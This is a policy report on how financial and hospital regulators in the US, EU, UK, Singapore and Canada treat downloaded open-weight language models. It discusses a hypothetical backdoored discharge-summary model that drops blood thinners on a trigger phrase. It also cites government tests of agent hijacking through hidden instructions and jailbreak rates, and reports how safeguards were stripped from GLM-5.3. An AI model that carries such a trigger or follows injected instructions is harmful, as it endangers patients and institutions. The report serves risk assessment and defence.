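The other main American text is the interagency guidance on third-party relationships, issued by the same three agencies in June 2023. They added a guide for community banks in May 2024, and the OCC's website still linked prominently to the 2023 guidance in November 2026. Like SR 26-2, it is guidance, not a regulation. It covers a relationship from planning through due diligence, contract negotiation and monitoring to termination, and calls for more care where the activity is critical to the bank.

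It is unclear whether downloading a model creates a third-party relationship. The agencies define the term as a business arrangement between a bank and another entity, "by contract or otherwise". The last two words suggest that a bank can have such a relationship without signing anything, but "arrangement" is an odd word for a download of Qwen when Alibaba doesn't know which banks have downloaded it. A narrow reading would leave a downloaded generative model outside both of the main American guidance documents, because SR 26-2 excludes generative models and the 2023 guidance covers only third-party relationships. A prudent bank should therefore take the broad reading and apply the 2023 guidance's stages as far as they fit.

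Suppose a regional bank wants a model to summarise business loan applications for its credit officers. It finds a derivative of Qwen that someone has quantised to 4 bits and uploaded under a username. (The bank is invented.)

Planning works almost normally. Without outside help, the bank can decide what the summaries are for, what data the model will see, what harm a bad summary could cause and whether its staff can oversee the tool. But it needs a rule that downloading a model counts as acquiring one, or the process may never start.

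Due diligence is difficult for downloaded models. Some of the usual questions about a supplier matter less, such as whether it is solvent, since the bank's copy of an Alibaba model would keep running if Alibaba closed, unlike a cloud provider's service. Other questions become more important and harder to answer, such as who could write to the training data, which contractors produced examples for post-training, and whether the developer looked for poisoned documents. A developer may publish some of this information, but it need not reply to a bank that asks for more. The bank may not even be able to identify the person behind the username.

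The 2023 guidance covers such gaps. If a bank can't get the information it wants, the agencies advise it to record what is missing, consider the risk, and look for other information, further controls or a different supplier. The loan bank could therefore proceed if it recorded that it knew nothing about the uploader and limited what the model could do. It seems better, though, for the bank to quantise Alibaba's original files itself, which would take a few hours and remove the uploader from the supply chain.

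The contract stage fails because the bank can only accept or decline the developer's licence. A bank would normally negotiate for performance standards, audit rights, prompt notice of incidents, control over subcontractors, compensation for losses and access for its regulators. Widely used open licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT provide none of these. They grant permission to use the files, supply them "as is" and disclaim liability as far as the law allows. The bank's regulators can't easily make up for this by examining the developer themselves. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal agencies examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but a developer that publishes a file for anyone to copy probably isn't performing one.

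The bank can do some of the monitoring by rerunning its tests, sampling the summaries and asking its credit officers about errors. It also doesn't have to worry about unannounced updates. But it may not be told about problems discovered later. If Alibaba found next year that someone had poisoned part of Qwen's training data, no contract would oblige it to warn this bank, and an anonymous uploader would be even less likely to. Someone on the bank's staff therefore has to follow the developer's announcements and the security research, and must be given time to do it.

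Termination is easier with a supplier of model weights than with almost any other supplier. The bank has no notice period to serve and no customer data to recover, and it can keep the old model running until the new one is ready. But it has to test the replacement and repeat any fine-tuning, because adjustments to one model's weights don't fit another's.

A bank can restore the missing stages by paying a software vendor or cloud provider that supplies the same model. The supplier will sign a contract, accept audits of its own operations and report its own incidents. But it did not train the model either, so it can't disclose details that only the developer knows. It might agree to compensate the bank for losses caused by a hidden fault, but that would not help the bank find out whether the fault existed. Narrower promises are probably more useful, such as naming the exact model and version,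 giving notice before replacing it, and handing over test results for the version the bank receives.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It has rules on a firm's own technology and rules on its suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) services. Only the rules on suppliers depend on the firm having a counterparty.

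DORA defines ICT services as digital and data services that a provider supplies through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A free, one-off download of model weights is probably not an ICT service, because nobody goes on providing anything after the files arrive. However, the template for the register of suppliers that every firm must keep includes software licensing as a type of ICT service, and an open-weight model comes with a licence. That category makes more sense for licences whose supplier provides updates or support, but a firm would do well to record its reasoning in case its supervisor disagrees.

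DORA still covers the weights because they become part of the firm's own systems, and the firm has to identify, protect and test its technology assets. The Commission's detailed rules under DORA also require a firm to analyse and test open-source software before it goes into live use, including the source code where feasible. Lawmakers evidently had ordinary programs in mind. Reading the source code of the software that runs a model is feasible and useful, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor in the weights. A firm that met the requirement this way would leave the weights, the larger part of what it downloaded, untested.

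If a cloud provider hosts the same model, however, the firm receives an ongoing service and must enter the provider in its register. The contract must describe the service, state where the provider processes data, set service levels and require the provider to help with incidents. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs rights of access, inspection and audit, and a workable exit plan. In November 2025 the European supervisory authorities designated 19 technology providers as critical, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The designation brought them under direct European oversight.

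All this oversight concerns the host. Suppose a European bank rents Moonshot AI's Kimi from a cloud company, as Revolut has done. An auditor could establish which files the host loads, who can alter them and where the prompts go, but not how Moonshot trained the model. If the host simply downloaded the weights, Moonshot is probably not a subcontractor in DORA's sense, and the bank's register might never mention it. The bank can easily fix this by writing the developer, model and version into the description of the service.

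### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by use. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit entry explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the bank in the previous section that sorts payment alerts would not be running a high-risk system on that ground. This part of the list also omits loans to companies, car and home insurance, and claims handling.

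The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, as part of an amending law called the Digital Omnibus.

An institution's duties depend on whether it is a "deployer", which uses a system, or a "provider", which develops one and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that buys a finished credit-scoring product is normally a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Before first use, deployers in credit scoring and in life and health insurance must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. But a bank that downloads weights and builds its own scoring system becomes the provider and must manage the system's risks, govern its data, write technical documentation and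 ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Two of the provider's duties apply directly to the weights. The technical documentation must describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. The cybersecurity article requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training" (the Act calls the second kind model poisoning). This is close to a legal duty to consider backdoors in downloaded weights. The article doesn't name a test or set a pass mark, and a provider could argue about which measures are appropriate when detection methods are immature, but it would be much harder to argue that a bank need not consider backdoors.

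The data duties are less clear. A provider must use training, validation and test data that meet quality standards, and must check that data for biases. The bank can do this for its own fine-tuning data, but for the trillions of tokens someone else used in pretraining, it can at most test the finished system for the biases that poor data would cause.

A bank might avoid these requirements by giving the model a smaller job, because the Act lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it only performs, for example, a preparatory task. This exemption does not apply to any system that profiles individuals. A tool that corrects the spelling in a mortgage file would probably qualify, but one that summarises an applicant's reliability from years of bank statements probably would not.

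The Act's exemptions for open models make the bank's position slightly worse. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases a model under a genuinely free licence and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. An open developer may therefore withhold information that the Act would otherwise guarantee to a bank that builds on the model, while the bank's own duties for a high-risk system stay the same.

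The exemption disappears for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of weights active for each token, N, and the number of training tokens, D. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model on which it built R1, which gives

6 · N · D = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

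Training V3 took about a third of the computing effort set as the threshold, not counting the extra training that turned it into R1. A model can therefore be powerful enough for a leading hospital or bank and still fall below the threshold, although the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. A bank that fine-tunes an open model does not normally take on the developer's duties, because under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines those duties apply only if the changes use more than about a third of the original computing effort.

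Another provision seems to address the missing counterparty, though it is doubtful that it works. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the rule means that a European bank that builds a credit scorer on Qwen should have a written agreement with Alibaba. A standard licence would be a weak agreement, because it offers no technical help and hardly any information. A bank in this position needs legal advice before December 2027, and might reasonably decide to use a supplier that will sign such an agreement.

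### Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. Accountability comes from using the AI to deliver a service, so it applies even if the institution has never dealt with the developer, and regardless of whether downloading a model creates a relationship between them.

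Bird & Bird's *Singapore* explains that, under the draft MAS published for comment in November 2025, relying on open-source models would not reduce an institution's accountability, and that MAS expected due diligence, contractual protections, contingency plans and continuing oversight. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, which covers the same draft, adds that controls on acquiring and deploying third-party AI should be proportionate to the importance of the risk. OCBC could do most of this for the Chinese and American models it reportedly runs, but a free download comes without contractual protection, so the bank would have to compensate with testing and limits on use.

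The parts of the MAS guidelines on oversight and risk management systems start to apply on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over the AI life cycle and on staff and technical capability follow on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. An institution could therefore have its committees and inventory in place a year before the controls on the model itself start to apply. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS also intends to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI. MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them isn't an offence, but how well an institution follows them can affect the regulator's view of its risk.

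The British equivalent of SR 26-2 is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, mostly larger ones. Its definition of a model allows qualitative inputs and outputs, including text, so a language model can fall within it. The American guidance defines models in terms of quantitative estimates and excludes generative AI.

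Under SS1/23, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate its own use of the product. If the bank downloads a model's weights, it can't confirm what validation the developer did beyond what the developer has published. It would have to validate the model itself or accept, and explain, a lower standard.

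Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. It applies the same life cycle of approval, validation and monitoring to models from outside the institution as to those built in-house. The guideline scales its expectations to risk, so a drafting assistant needs less attention than a model that prices mortgages. Of the three countries' texts, E-23 most clearly treats a downloaded model as a model, but like the others it does not prescribe tests for weights.

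### Rules written for insurers

American states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, including generative AI. Each state can issue the bulletin as its own, and about half have done so. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for governing their AI systems. The bulletin also states that existing laws on unfair trade practices and claims settlement apply to decisions that AI makes or supports.

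The bulletin calls for due diligence on third parties to make sure that decisions based on acquired data or systems meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer itself. Where appropriate, contracts should give the insurer audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. An insurer using free weights will have no such contract, but it can still show what it tested, which may be more relevant to an insurance regulator. For example, it could check without the developer's help whether a claims model rates letters in imperfect English as less credible.

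The NAIC has also been working on a framework for third-party data and models, under which vendors serving insurers would register with state regulators and answer their questions. This could help considerably when a pricing vendor's product contains someone else's weights, because the regulator could ask the vendor which weights it uses. The framework would do little about a developer that publishes weights but sells nothing to insurers.

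In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk, which includes AI used in most claims handling and most car and home insurance. EIOPA expects insurers to take measures in proportion to the risk, covering data governance, fairness, records, explainability, human oversight and security. The insurer stays responsible when a third party developed the system. If the supplier won't disclose enough, the insurer should seek other assurance through contract terms, audits or its own tests. For a downloaded model, only the insurer's own tests are available.

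The rules below do not depend on the country where a developer is based. Some governments have proposed separate restrictions on Chinese models, and medical devices have their own rules.

| Rule | Binding? | Covers generative AI? | Explicit demand about weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, SR 26-2 (April 2026) | No | No | Applies to third-party "parameter values", but only in models within its scope |
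| OCC examiner framework (November 2026) | No | Yes, mainly | No; provenance is a factor that a bank may consider |
| US third-party guidance (2023) | No | Yes, without naming it | No |
| US Treasury AI framework (February 2026) | No, voluntary | Yes | No specific test |
| EU DORA (since January 2025) | Yes | Yes, as part of a firm's technology | No; open-source software needs testing before live use |
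| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus) | Yes | Yes, in listed uses | Yes; providers must document pre-trained systems and, where appropriate, guard against model poisoning |
| Singapore's MAS guidelines (phases in October 2027 and October 2028) | No, but they influence supervision | Yes | No specific test reported; institutions answer for AI that third parties develop |
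| UK SS1/23 (since May 2024) | No, but supervisors expect compliance | Yes, if it meets the definition of a model | No; vendor models should meet the bank's own validation standards |
| Canada's E-23 (from May 2027) | No, but supervisors expect compliance | Yes | No; outside models go through the same life cycle |
| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | The bulletin no, the insurance laws behind it yes | Yes | No |
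| EIOPA opinion (2025) | No, but it interprets binding law | Yes, outside the AI Act's high-risk uses | No |

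## What do the rules for hospitals require?

American hospitals must protect patient data in every model they run, but no federal rule in force specifically requires them to search the weights for hidden behaviour. Whether privacy law applies depends on who handles the data, and whether medical-device law applies depends on what the tool is for. Another federal rule required some software developers to disclose how they had trained and tested a model, but the government is removing that requirement at the end of 2026.

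Suppose a hospital downloads a derivative of Qwen and runs it on its own servers to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. A doctor checks and signs each draft. The hospital doesn't know that the model leaves blood thinners off the drug list whenever the notes contain a certain phrase.

### Patient data under HIPAA

HIPAA is the main American health privacy law. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle electronic patient information for them. Each must carry out a risk analysis and then reduce the risks to a reasonable level. The analysis must accurately and thoroughly assess threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of that information. Any model that processes patient records needs this analysis, whether it was free or purchased.

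For the discharge tool, the hospital would check who can log in to the server, whether the software around the model sends anything out, and how long the server keeps prompts and drafts, which are effectively a second copy of the records. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own notes, it should also protect the new weights, because language models sometimes memorise training text and can reproduce it.

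It is less clear that the analysis must cover planted behaviour. A model with access to email or the web could leak records when it met a trigger, which is plainly a threat to confidentiality. The missing blood thinner is a harder case. The rule defines integrity to mean that nobody has altered or destroyed data without authority, but the model doesn't touch the existing record, and an authorised doctor signs the new text. The rule also covers malicious software, which it defines as software designed to damage or disrupt a system. That definition fits a model that omits a drug only awkwardly. A careful hospital would include both faults in its analysis, though it could probably argue that the rule didn't require it to include the omitted drug.

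A "business associate" is a person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information on a hospital's behalf, and the hospital needs a written agreement with each one. When a hospital downloads Qwen, Alibaba, the person who quantised the model and the site that hosted the file don't become associates, because they receive no patient information. A vendor that installs the tool on the hospital's servers isn't an associate merely because it sold software, but it becomes one if its support staff need to see patient records. A cloud host that runs the model is an associate. Under government guidance, a host that stores only encrypted records and has no key is one too. The hospital also needs an agreement with any contractor who fine-tunes the model on patient notes.

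The agreement limits what the associate may do with the data. The associate must safeguard it, report breaches, bind its subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the agreement ends. These requirements don't cover how the model was trained.

The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025 and has not finalised it. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classes the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that these dates are only projections, and Alston & Bird (2026) expects that the proposal may still go ahead in some form. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) describes renewed pressure for an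 update since the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, the largest breach of health records in American history.

Under the proposal, hospitals would have to keep an inventory of their technology, encrypt patient data and scan for vulnerabilities. The department's commentary included AI tools that handle patient information in that inventory, so a hospital would at least have to record that it was running the model. The scans would be less useful, because a vulnerability scanner checks software against a catalogue of known flaws and would miss a backdoor in the weights. Clark Hill advises health care organisations to use the extra time to update their risk analyses and review their oversight of associates.

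### When a model is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, so general-purpose Qwen weights are not a device, but a product built on them can be. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, electronic patient records and some decision support for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency currently interprets the exclusion for decision support.

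Covington (2026) lists the four conditions for the exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA doubts that a professional can do this review when a decision is urgent.

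Small changes to the discharge tool could therefore change its legal status.

| What the tool does | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Condenses the notes into a draft for a doctor | Not a device, though the FDA has not settled the point | It helps with documentation |
| Also suggests a drug, and shows the notes and guideline behind the suggestion | Not a device, or a device on which the FDA doesn't enforce its rules | A doctor can check the basis |
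| Suggests a drug without showing why | Device | A doctor can't review the basis independently |
| Interprets the patient's heart trace | Device | It analyses a signal |
| Advises the patient directly on treatment | Device | The exclusion covers only tools for professionals |

The nearest official example is software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis. The FDA may choose not to regulate such a tool if a professional stays involved, the tool doesn't analyse the image itself and any recommendation rests on "well-understood and accepted sources". According to Covington, the agency has previously treated help with clinical documentation as administrative, but its view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear. The guidance doesn't address AI directly, although the FDA presented it as about AI.

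The condition about sources is hard for a language model to meet when it recommends a drug from what it learned in pretraining, because nobody can say which texts the recommendation came from. If the hospital puts a treatment guideline in the prompt and the model quotes it, a doctor can check the quotation.

The plain version of the tool probably falls outside device regulation, even though omitting a blood thinner from the draft could kill someone. The main protection is the doctor's review, but an omission is harder to notice than a false statement because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

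It is also uncertain how device rules would apply to a hospital that builds a tool only for its own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

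### Device makers and other people's weights

If a vendor sells a version of the tool that recommends drugs and the FDA treats it as a device, the vendor is responsible for the whole product, including parts it didn't build. Under the FDA's quality rules, the vendor must evaluate its suppliers and verify that what they provide meets its requirements. Under the agency's guidance on off-the-shelf software, a maker remains responsible for the device's safety even though it gives up control over how others develop that software. With free model weights, the vendor has to rely on its own testing.

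Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The agency last revised its cybersecurity guidance in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. A component list can show that a product runs its model on outdated software, but an entry reading "Qwen3-32B" would not show who wrote the training data.

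The FDA came closest to asking about hidden behaviour in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It said makers should consider data poisoning as a threat and describe the training data. A maker that fine-tuned Qwen would have first-hand knowledge only of its own fine-tuning data. The draft did not prescribe a test for backdoors, and FDA guidance isn't binding even when final.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate regulatory expectations. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019, and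 the main guidance followed years later.

The idea most relevant to third-party weights is a voluntary "master file" of confidential information that a model's developer, or a platform that provides the model, would send to the FDA. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), it might cover architecture, the provenance of training data, known limitations, failure modes, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. Submitting the file would not get the model cleared for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe.

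This could work well for a closed model whose developer wants hospital customers. It seems less promising for open weights, because Alibaba would gain little from preparing a file for American companies that pay it nothing. A cloud provider that hosts Qwen could submit the file instead, but it couldn't document training data it had never seen.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. It is considering benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, such as running the tool on real patient records or in "shadow" mode, where staff don't act on its output. These tests would measure ordinary errors much better than a knowledge exam does. They would probably miss the discharge tool's fault, for the same reason that a bank's random sample misses a rare trigger phrase.

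The agency also asked whether closer monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is sceptical, since the FDA has suggested this trade before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She also objects that the agency's paper doesn't explain how makers should define a generative device's requirements, although the pass marks for any test depend on them. Monitoring would help with hidden faults only if someone compared summaries with the full record, because a count of doctors' corrections wouldn't include omissions the doctors hadn't noticed.

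### Changes to a model inside a device

A maker must generally file a new FDA submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. A plan to fine-tune the discharge model every six months on new notes, with fixed pass marks, could fit this format.

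Replacing Qwen with its successor would be much harder to describe in advance, because every weight might differ and the developer might not have started training the new model yet. For this reason, Hall Render sees a tension between generative systems and plans that describe changes in advance. One option in the discussion paper is to rerun the original benchmarks after each change, which would detect a loss of ability but not a newly planted backdoor.

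Downloaded weights have an advantage here, because no outside developer can change them in a device already in use. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the FDA asked how makers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies held responsible, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That is reasonable when a vendor supplies the product. But if a hospital downloads weights and builds the tool itself, the same argument would make the hospital liable, unless the FDA extended responsibility to the developer of the general-purpose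 model.

### The transparency duty that HTI-5 removes

Most American hospitals use record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how to validate, maintain and monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

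HTI-1 applied to developers of certified software, so it would not have covered the hospital's downloaded model. If a records company had built the same tool into its product, whether the rule applied would have depended on what the tool did. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a broad definition, which includes any trained model that supports decisions through a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A tool that flagged risky drug combinations would fit this definition, but one that only shortened notes might not.

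None of the attributes covered backdoors, but a hospital could still have learned that the product contained Qwen, or noticed that the answer about training data was vague.

ONC finalised a further rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14, a retreat that *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes as significant. The final rule still removes the AI disclosure requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and a few amendments follow on 1 January (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). After the rule takes effect, a hospital that wants the same information will have to ask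 for it in its contract.

### Voluntary guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, on 17 September 2025. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and lists its themes, including governance, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask vendors how they tested a tool, what its known limits are and whether the test data resembled the hospital's own patients. It should then validate the tool locally and keep monitoring it, with more effort for tools closer to patient care.

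Local validation is the most useful part for the discharge tool. The hospital could have the model draft summaries for several hundred past stays and ask pharmacists to compare each drug list with the record. This would show how often the model omits a drug in ordinary cases, a figure that few of the Chinese hospitals described earlier have published. It would probably miss the planted fault, and the questions for vendors don't help when a hospital downloads the model directly.

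In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI, and the coalition published accompanying playbooks. According to Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the playbooks cover the oversight of outside vendors, while the certification assesses an organisation's governance, not individual AI products. MedWrench notes that organisations can apply without Joint Commission accreditation. A hospital with sound procedures for choosing and monitoring its tools could therefore be certified and still run the faulty model.

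### Britain and the European Union

British authorities are more willing to treat a summarising tool as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency considers a general-purpose language model without medical claims unlikely to be a device, but thinks one adapted for a medical purpose probably is. NHS England said in April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, that generative summarisation would likely make a product a device.

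English health service standards also require a clinical safety assessment from both the maker of health software and the organisation that deploys it. Each must keep a log of hazards and record how it has reduced them. A hospital that builds on downloaded weights must do both assessments. One obvious hazard to log would be a blood thinner missing from the draft's drug list, whether through an ordinary error or a planted one. The hospital could guard against both, for example, by using conventional software to compare the list with the pharmacy's records and warn the doctor about any difference.

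In the EU, too, a general-purpose model becomes part of a medical device only when someone gives it a medical purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs review by an independent body before sale, and that requirement also makes its AI high-risk under the AI Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Act's provision on poisoned pre-trained components would apply to this AI from August 2028. However, the Commission has separately proposed to loosen how the Act applies to medical devices.

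A hospital that builds the discharge tool for its own use may avoid these requirements. EU law lets health institutions make devices in-house without the independent review if they document the design, manage quality properly and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Because the tool is exempt from that review, it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the provision on poisoned components would not apply.

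## How much does it matter that a model was developed abroad?

A model's country of origin matters a great deal when an institution sends data to the developer's service, and less when it runs the weights on its own servers. People discussing Chinese models tend to mix up four concerns: where the data goes, how the weights behave, what the law may forbid, and what happens if the supplier cuts the institution off. Local hosting removes most of the concern about where data goes and makes the institution less dependent on the developer, but it doesn't change how the weights behave.

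| Concern | Using the developer's own service | Running the weights on the institution's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer receives every prompt, and its government may be able to demand them | Prompts stay inside unless the surrounding software sends them out |
| Behaviour | Depends on the weights and on any filters the developer adds | Depends on the same weights, without the developer's filters |
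| Law | Sanctions could end payments and access at once | No general American ban on private use in November 2026, but some government work is off limits |
| Dependence | The developer or a government can end access | The existing copy keeps working, but new versions may not arrive |

DeepSeek's own service stores users' data in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Italy's privacy regulator moved to block the service in January 2025. Neither fact matters much to a bank that downloads DeepSeek's weights, because the weights are a file of numbers and can't send data by themselves. The bank still has to block outgoing connections from the server and limit what an agent with email or web access can do. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two congressional committees acknowledged, in a study otherwise full of warnings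 about these models, that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company runs them on American servers.

### How Chinese models behave in government tests

The most detailed public tests come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models did worse on nearly all of them, but the security results matter more here.

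One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. In another test, which used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests so that a model doesn't refuse them), R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

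For a bank, hijacking is a more serious weakness than jailbreaking. A loan applicant could hide an instruction in an uploaded business plan, and an agent that summarised the plan might follow it. Jailbreaks matter more if the tool answers customers than if only trained staff can use it.

A newer result suggests that being Chinese does not in itself make a model insecure. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model and picked the most effective for each combination of four malicious tasks and three routes (email, calendar events and documents). None of them worked. When the testers used software that kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models they tried, though not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same government, so the difference between their models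 probably has more to do with how and when each company trained its model.

The comparison with closed models is also slightly unfair to open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the security of the closed American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters on. The comparison is fair for what a customer receives but a poor guide to the weights alone. A bank that hosts an open model from any country has to add its own filters.

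A model's political slant follows its country of origin fairly closely. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An English-language test would have missed most of the slant. This hardly matters for a discharge summary, but OCBC reportedly uses DeepSeek to analyse market trends, and a bank doing that in Chinese should check what the model writes about Taiwan or Chinese state companies.

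### Dangerous to use, or dangerous in other people's hands?

Most of the newer official testing has been about cyberattacks. In July 2026, the British and American testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They had Kimi K3 attempt an attack on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to complete, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

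CAISI's latest assessment of a Chinese model, published on 17 September 2026, covers GLM-5.3 and ranks it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) discuss that assessment and report their own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, so readers might want the government's result as well as theirs. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that stripping out the safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

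The danger these results describe for banks and hospitals comes mostly from criminals using the model, and criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not a given bank does. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek from its own offices would not have made a victim any safer from these attacks.

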